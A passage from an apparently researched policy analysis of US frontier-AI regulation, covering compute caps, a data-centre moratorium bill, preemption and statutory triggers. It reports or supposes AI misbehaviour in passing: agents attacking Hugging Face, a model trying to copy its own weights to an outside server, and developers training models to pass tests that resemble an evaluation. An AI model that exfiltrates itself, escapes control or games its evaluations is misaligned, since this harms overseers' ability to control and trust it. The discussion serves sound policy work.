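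Under the Act, officials would learn which country a chip is in but not how many operations it performs. The Act doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", in a statement quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia has since weakened that argument by saying on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own software, which can track where its processors are.

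### A ban on new data centres

Another bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026, would restrict data centres. Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress* lists it as S. 4214 and H.R. 9442. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Like other pending bills, it will lapse on 3 January.

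The text, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt the construction and upgrading of any data centre used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that:

- make the government review and approve AI products before release
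- prevent job losses from AI and share its profits with the public
- protect electricity bills and the environment from new data centres
- let affected communities refuse a data centre
- expressly end the moratorium

Existing data centres could still be used for training. A site at the 20-megawatt threshold holds about 20,000 H100s, enough to pass 10^26 operations in under five months. The moratorium would roughly freeze the country's total computing speed but would not limit the size of each training run. Even the freeze is uncertain, because the bill doesn't define "upgrading". If the term doesn't cover replacing old chips with faster ones, computing speed could keep rising at existing sites.

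MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that restrictions on data centres were on the ballot in 40 jurisdictions in November and that voters approved them almost everywhere, according to preliminary results. In an exit poll, 76% of voters opposed new data centres in their communities. But much of the opposition concerns power bills, water and pollution, so it may not turn into support for a compute cap. A developer could comply with a cap and still build an unpopular data centre to run its existing models.

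### Would foreign rivals overtake?

The most common objection is that a cap would hold back the countries that obey it while others caught up. Supporters largely accept that this would happen if only one country adopted a cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition and press other states to join, with sanctions if necessary.

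Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests starting with American leverage. In its example, the US government asks companies to stay under 10^27 operations if they are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. That would cover many foreign developers, but fewer in China each year, so a cap meant to prevent superintelligence anywhere would need China's consent. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If each did only a quarter of the work of the chips in the table, those 572,000 chips could together pass 10^27 operations in about 200 days.

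The Townhall article, by a former congressman, also argues that export controls create foreign competitors. In 1998 he voted for strict export rules on satellites, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He thinks chip controls have helped Huawei in the same way. They probably have to some extent, though China was already trying to develop its own chip industry before the controls began. This is an argument against the chip bills but not against a compute cap, which would limit what American developers train and need not restrict chip sales.

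The heads of some leading companies have said they would accept a slowdown if it applied to everyone. The findings in Sanders's bill cite two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their condition makes verification more important, because neither could know that competitors had slowed down without some of the checks described above.

### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues concede that a cap would prevent useful models as well as dangerous ones, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Their ceiling would make it illegal, for example, to train a larger successor to ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model that took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train.

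They reply that people could keep using today's models, which companies are still learning to apply, and that models trained under the ceiling would also improve. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of efficiency gains, a run of 10^24 operations two years from now would match a run of 3.6 × 10^25 today, which is more than GPT-4 took. But the same gains mean that the ceiling would soon stop limiting capability unless officials kept lowering it.

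The disagreement is mainly about the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These answers are personal judgements that no experiment has tested. Someone who put the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject a ceiling of 10^24 and still accept one of 10^27, which would be much less burdensome in the near term.

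### Catching up when a cap ends

Critics also worry about what happens when a government lifts the cap. Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 operations lasts for several years while factories keep making chips. On the day it ends, a developer could start a training run of 10^27 operations. By Ho and colleagues' formula, that thousandfold increase in compute would raise capability by slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. People would get little warning of what the new model could do.

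Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps with tests in between, much as Avin proposes for licences. Quotas on chip production would also help, because fewer chips would be available when the cap ended.

Better training methods are harder to hold back. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Under a compute cap alone, researchers could keep improving their techniques and later use them all at once. The problem is limited because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Some of the most valuable techniques also show their full benefit only at scale, and a cap would prevent researchers from testing them properly.

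Scher therefore wants governments to restrict some AI research as well, and lists 28 ways to check or support such a restriction. These include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside AI companies and reviews of training code. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

### Surveillance

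Governments would have to monitor a great deal of computing to enforce a cap. Ansari lists the dangers other researchers identified, including leaks of trade secrets, loss of privacy, and corrupt or authoritarian officials misusing chip registries. If chips had a remote off switch, the countries that produce them would gain power over the countries that import them.

A lower ceiling would require much more intrusive monitoring. For a ceiling of 10^27, officials could concentrate on data centres above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 of these worldwide. For 10^24, officials would have to consider sites with as few as 100 chips, which draw about 0.1 megawatts. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size. Most contain few or no AI chips, but officials would have to find out which ones do. The 16-chip rule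 would extend monitoring to university departments and small companies, but not to homes.

Supporters answer that many checks needn't reveal what a customer is working on. A cloud company can count chip-hours without reading any code, and a meter on a chip could report only a total. Scher and colleagues expect better on-chip mechanisms to allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections. That hardware doesn't exist yet, so the early years of a cap would be the most intrusive.

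Restrictions on research would go much further than counting computing operations. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and polygraphs, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work as screening tools. In the United States, a ban on publishing certain AI research would face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a ban on large training runs. A government could adopt a compute cap without these measures, but its developers could then prepare for the end of the cap.

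## Whether the steps must come in this order

Most American lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI have begun with disclosure and left stricter measures for later. The argument for this order is that early steps produce the information and build the institutions that later ones need, that early steps are easier to pass, and that there is enough time to take the steps one after another.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out much of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 AI looked likely to become dangerous, but nobody knew exactly how or which tests would reveal the danger. A detailed law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the worst risks, while transparency laws would collect evidence that legislators could use later. He thinks that phase is over and wants compulsory tests like those for aircraft, with a power to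 block or reverse a release. Tougher measures might follow if the strongest systems came to resemble nuclear material.

### What officials learn from disclosure

Disclosure helps most when the next step needs the same facts. An official deciding whether to stop a model has to know what it can do and how its safeguards have failed, which test results, incident reports and audits all help show. A licensing authority would want the same records, because a company that keeps losing control of its models is a poor candidate for a licence to train a larger one.

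Companies may be less candid in these records than they appear. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He concludes that the company will, if necessary, file one document for the law and use another "for real". Legislators who study such filings may learn more about what lawyers think the law requires than about how the company works.

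Officials need different facts to enforce a compute cap. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires developers to state in their safety plans how many chips they have, where the chips are or who else rents them. An auditor checking whether a company follows its plan therefore has no reason to find out. Someone who owns 10,000 chips but has never started to train a frontier model doesn't have to file anything. Officials could receive complete and accurate reports for years and still not know whether someone was secretly exceeding a cap.

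They would have to get those facts from chip manufacturers, cloud companies and inspections, which would take years. By the estimates Ansari cites, manufacturers who began in January 2027 would get metered chips into general use by mid-2032 at the earliest. If Congress first spent three years studying disclosures, the earliest date would slip to mid-2035. A chip registry also becomes harder to complete with every chip sold before it exists. Starting a registry wouldn't commit the government to a cap, and officials could use it to enforce export controls in the meantime.

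### Whether auditors lead to an agency

Audits could help prepare for a licensing agency. More people would learn to test frontier models, testing methods would improve, and the Commerce Department would read the results. An auditor who checks how well a company protects its model weights already does part of a licensing official's job.

But most of the expertise would be in private firms that developers pay. An official who licenses auditors may become good at judging their applications without testing a model. After a few years, auditors and developers would both have a reason to tell Congress that a public agency was unnecessary.

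A regulator can have the legal power to refuse approval but lack the expertise to use it well. This happened in aviation, which Amodei takes as his model. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and its own engineers knew too little about the flight-control software later involved in two crashes. The crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and a House committee later listed excessive delegation among the causes.

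The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private assessors are needed. The government uses them to check the cloud services it buys because there are too many for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* would start with government assessors and gradually hand the work over if a healthy private market developed. This order would be more likely to produce an agency capable of running a licensing system, if the government could hire the testers. The Institute expects testers' pay to be a bigger constraint than computing costs.

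### What legislators will pass

Recent history mostly supports the claim that mild measures pass more easily. Senators discussed licences in 2023, but Congress enacted none. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill, in 2024, then signed SB 53, a much narrower bill with disclosure rules, in 2025. Illinois added compulsory audits in 2026. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

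Congress, however, hasn't passed even a disclosure law for frontier models. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme. Once officials were worried enough, they skipped the lower steps and acted without the hearings and deadlines that a well-designed law would have imposed.

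US drug law developed in a similar order, but took 56 years. A 1906 act dealt mainly with false labels and adulterated products. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and a year later Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If officials didn't object within a set time, sales could begin. Congress didn't require officials to approve a drug before sale, or companies to prove that it worked, until 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, mostly abroad. The earlier laws gave the agency staff and experience, but Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws after disasters. Advocates of AI regulation who take whatever can pass may therefore have to wait for a disaster to get stricter rules.

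### Whether there is time

Amodei changed his timetable within three months. In June he warned against getting ahead of the emerging dangers. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

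Amodei's forecast would put the danger between March and September 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, large developers would have until at least March 2028 to publish their safety plans, so even the first step would come too late if Amodei is right. But his forecast is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation to support it.

His essay has a sequence of its own, and he says that its three parts need not come strictly in order:

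- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei explaining that laws take time and companies should set standards in parallel. He compares the evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors can demand records by law, while METR needs the company's consent. According to thezvi, companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. The second part would probably need government help, because competitors who agree to limit their progress could break antitrust law.

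More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had made a related request on 28 July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want the tools ready and are not asking for a slowdown now. This departs from a strict sequence, because governments would prepare for a late step before deciding whether to take it.

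Companies have trouble slowing down on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players who would all gain from cooperating but each fear that a rival won't cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

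President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. WLRN reports that on 14 September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the danger is imaginary, none of the steps is urgent. If losing the race to China is the greater danger, a slowdown could do harm. In answer to the second point, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

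Policy partly determines how much time there is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The delay would also give legislators longer to work through the sequence. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

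### Stop, climb or pause

Those who would stop at disclosure doubt that officials can know enough to regulate further. Amodei's June essay includes their best argument, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can burden companies without making anyone safer. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* comes close to this position, though it adds audits and government tests. Under the blueprint, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, make the decision and remain accountable for severe harm. This would prevent an official from blocking a product out of spite or excessive caution. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that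 disclosure doesn't prevent a dangerous release and that liability can't undo a catastrophe.

Supporters of a gradual approach accept that officials know too little today, but expect them to learn. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter touch and adapt it as models become more capable and evaluators improve. Representative Lori Trahan told Hendrix that she starts with transparency, and in this case auditing, because other policies become possible once legislators can see what companies are doing. Early mistakes are also easier to correct, since a bad reporting form does less damage than a bad licensing system. But nothing forces the next step, so the process can stall wherever companies and legislators are comfortable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now favours taking several steps at once, through a single law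 combining risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

People who want to start with a pause think Congress is too slow to legislate while development continues. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes Irreplaceable, a group that launched a campaign in early December, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A pause would also make delay hurt developers, who would then want a quick decision. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a pause as part of his ban on superintelligence. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states could move ahead, people would lose the benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Thezvi wants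 him to say whether he would accept a pause that included everyone, which would remove the objection about foreign rivals but not the one about lost benefits.

### How preemption could fix the sequence

Federal law could stop states from taking further steps. The proposals differ in which state laws they would displace and when states could act again.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | What happens to the sequence |
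|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws on how developers build models | States wait until the provision expires after three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Catastrophic-risk duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only Congress can strengthen these duties |
| Trahan's reported rewrite | Only laws weaker than the federal one | States can go further |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Congress adopts the states' rules, then takes over |
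| ARI's conditions | None before a strong federal law exists, then only on the functions it covers | States continue until Congress catches up |

As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarises it, Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't list emergency powers, training licences or compute caps among the matters closed to states. Read literally, the section would stop Illinois from strengthening its audits but not from requiring a training licence. Developers would argue in court that a state licence conflicted with the federal scheme. California's recommended safety standards are a harder case, because a rule on how good a safety plan must be could count as a transparency duty or as something else. The section would preserve general laws, rules for people who use AI, protections for children and the states' own purchasing rules.

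Preemption could also take effect before the federal system works. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this objection to OpenAI's blueprint, since Congress can preempt state laws at once while tests and auditors take years to develop. If the FRONTIER Act preempted state law on enactment, California's largest developers could stop following their published plans at least a year before the federal duty began. Congress could avoid this by ending each state duty on the day the matching federal one starts.

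The June draft would have set a deadline for Congress to return to the subject. Trahan told Hendrix that preemption would end in December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026, and called this a "forcing function". She did not want another Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for users' posts and that Congress never had to re-evaluate. Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years. If Congress did nothing, companies would lose their protection from state laws and safety advocates would lose the federal duties, so both would have a reason to negotiate. State laws that legislatures hadn't repealed would probably apply again, but the offices that enforced them might have lost their staff. The July summary lists no expiry date.

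Trahan's rewrite, which Lau and colleagues describe based on a Politico report, would let states keep adopting stricter rules. Courts would need a way to decide which state laws are weaker than federal law. California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports is clearly weaker than a federal limit of 72 hours. But a state law with a 48-hour deadline and smaller fines would be stricter on timing and weaker on penalties, so Congress should specify whether courts compare whole laws or individual duties.

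Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states develop and refine a common set of rules, and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. Lehane (2026) repeated the idea for the company in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The blueprint says the laws of California, New York and Illinois should be the foundation of federal law and "not its endpoint". But if Congress then preempted those laws, states could no longer try out the next set of frontier safety rules, so the method would work only once.

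Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws, such as Representative Erin Houchin, want to spare companies from following 50 different sets of state laws (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, opposes preemption because states would lose the power to protect working people. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. AP reported that, as of 4 December 2026, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

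### Triggers for the next step

Congress could also write a stricter step into law now and have it take effect only after a specified event. US banking law has worked this way since 1991. When a bank's tangible equity, roughly the owners' money left to absorb losses, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally take control of the bank within 90 days. Congress adopted the rule after regulators let failing banks stay open and lose more money.

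The FRONTIER Act has a partial trigger because it requires the IVO to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. But any resulting order affects only the model of the developer involved, and the rules for everyone else stay the same.

Under a full trigger, for example, Congress might create a training licence in 2027 but suspend it until a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server in at least 5% of the tasks in a standard test. Ninety days after an official certified the result, every developer would need a licence for any training run larger than that model's.

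An evaluator gives a new model 200 tasks and sees nine attempts, or 4.5%. The result is below the threshold, but if the tasks are independent, it is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%. Even 90 attempts in 2,000 tasks would leave a range of roughly 3.7% to 5.5%. The law would therefore have to specify the number of tasks and what happens when the result is unclear. The developer could also train the model to behave well on tasks that resemble the test.

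Congress could instead use an incident as the trigger, such as another attack by escaped agents on an outside company. People would argue less about whether the trigger had occurred, but the next step would come only after the harm. If the trigger depended on developers' own reports, developers would also have another reason not to report incidents.

A trigger based on how far AI systems build their own successors would address Amodei's main concern. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure this. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with help from frontier developers, who would have a say in the test that determines when stricter rules apply to them.

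Who certifies the result matters as much as the threshold. A developer has an interest in finding a result just below the threshold, such as 4.9%. An IVO is more independent, but developers choose and pay it, and a single finding that the threshold had been met would impose licences on all its potential clients. The Under Secretary doesn't depend on developers' fees, but serves in an administration whose president may regard the danger as a hoax.

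Congress could divide the work between an IVO and a government laboratory. The IVO would have to report any result above 3%, so nine attempts in 200 would be enough. The laboratory would then repeat the test with more tasks, none of which the developer had seen. If the second result reached 5%, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to certify it or publish reasons for refusing, and a court could review either decision. If the Under Secretary did neither in that time, the result would count as certified. OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default, because a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline for evaluating it.
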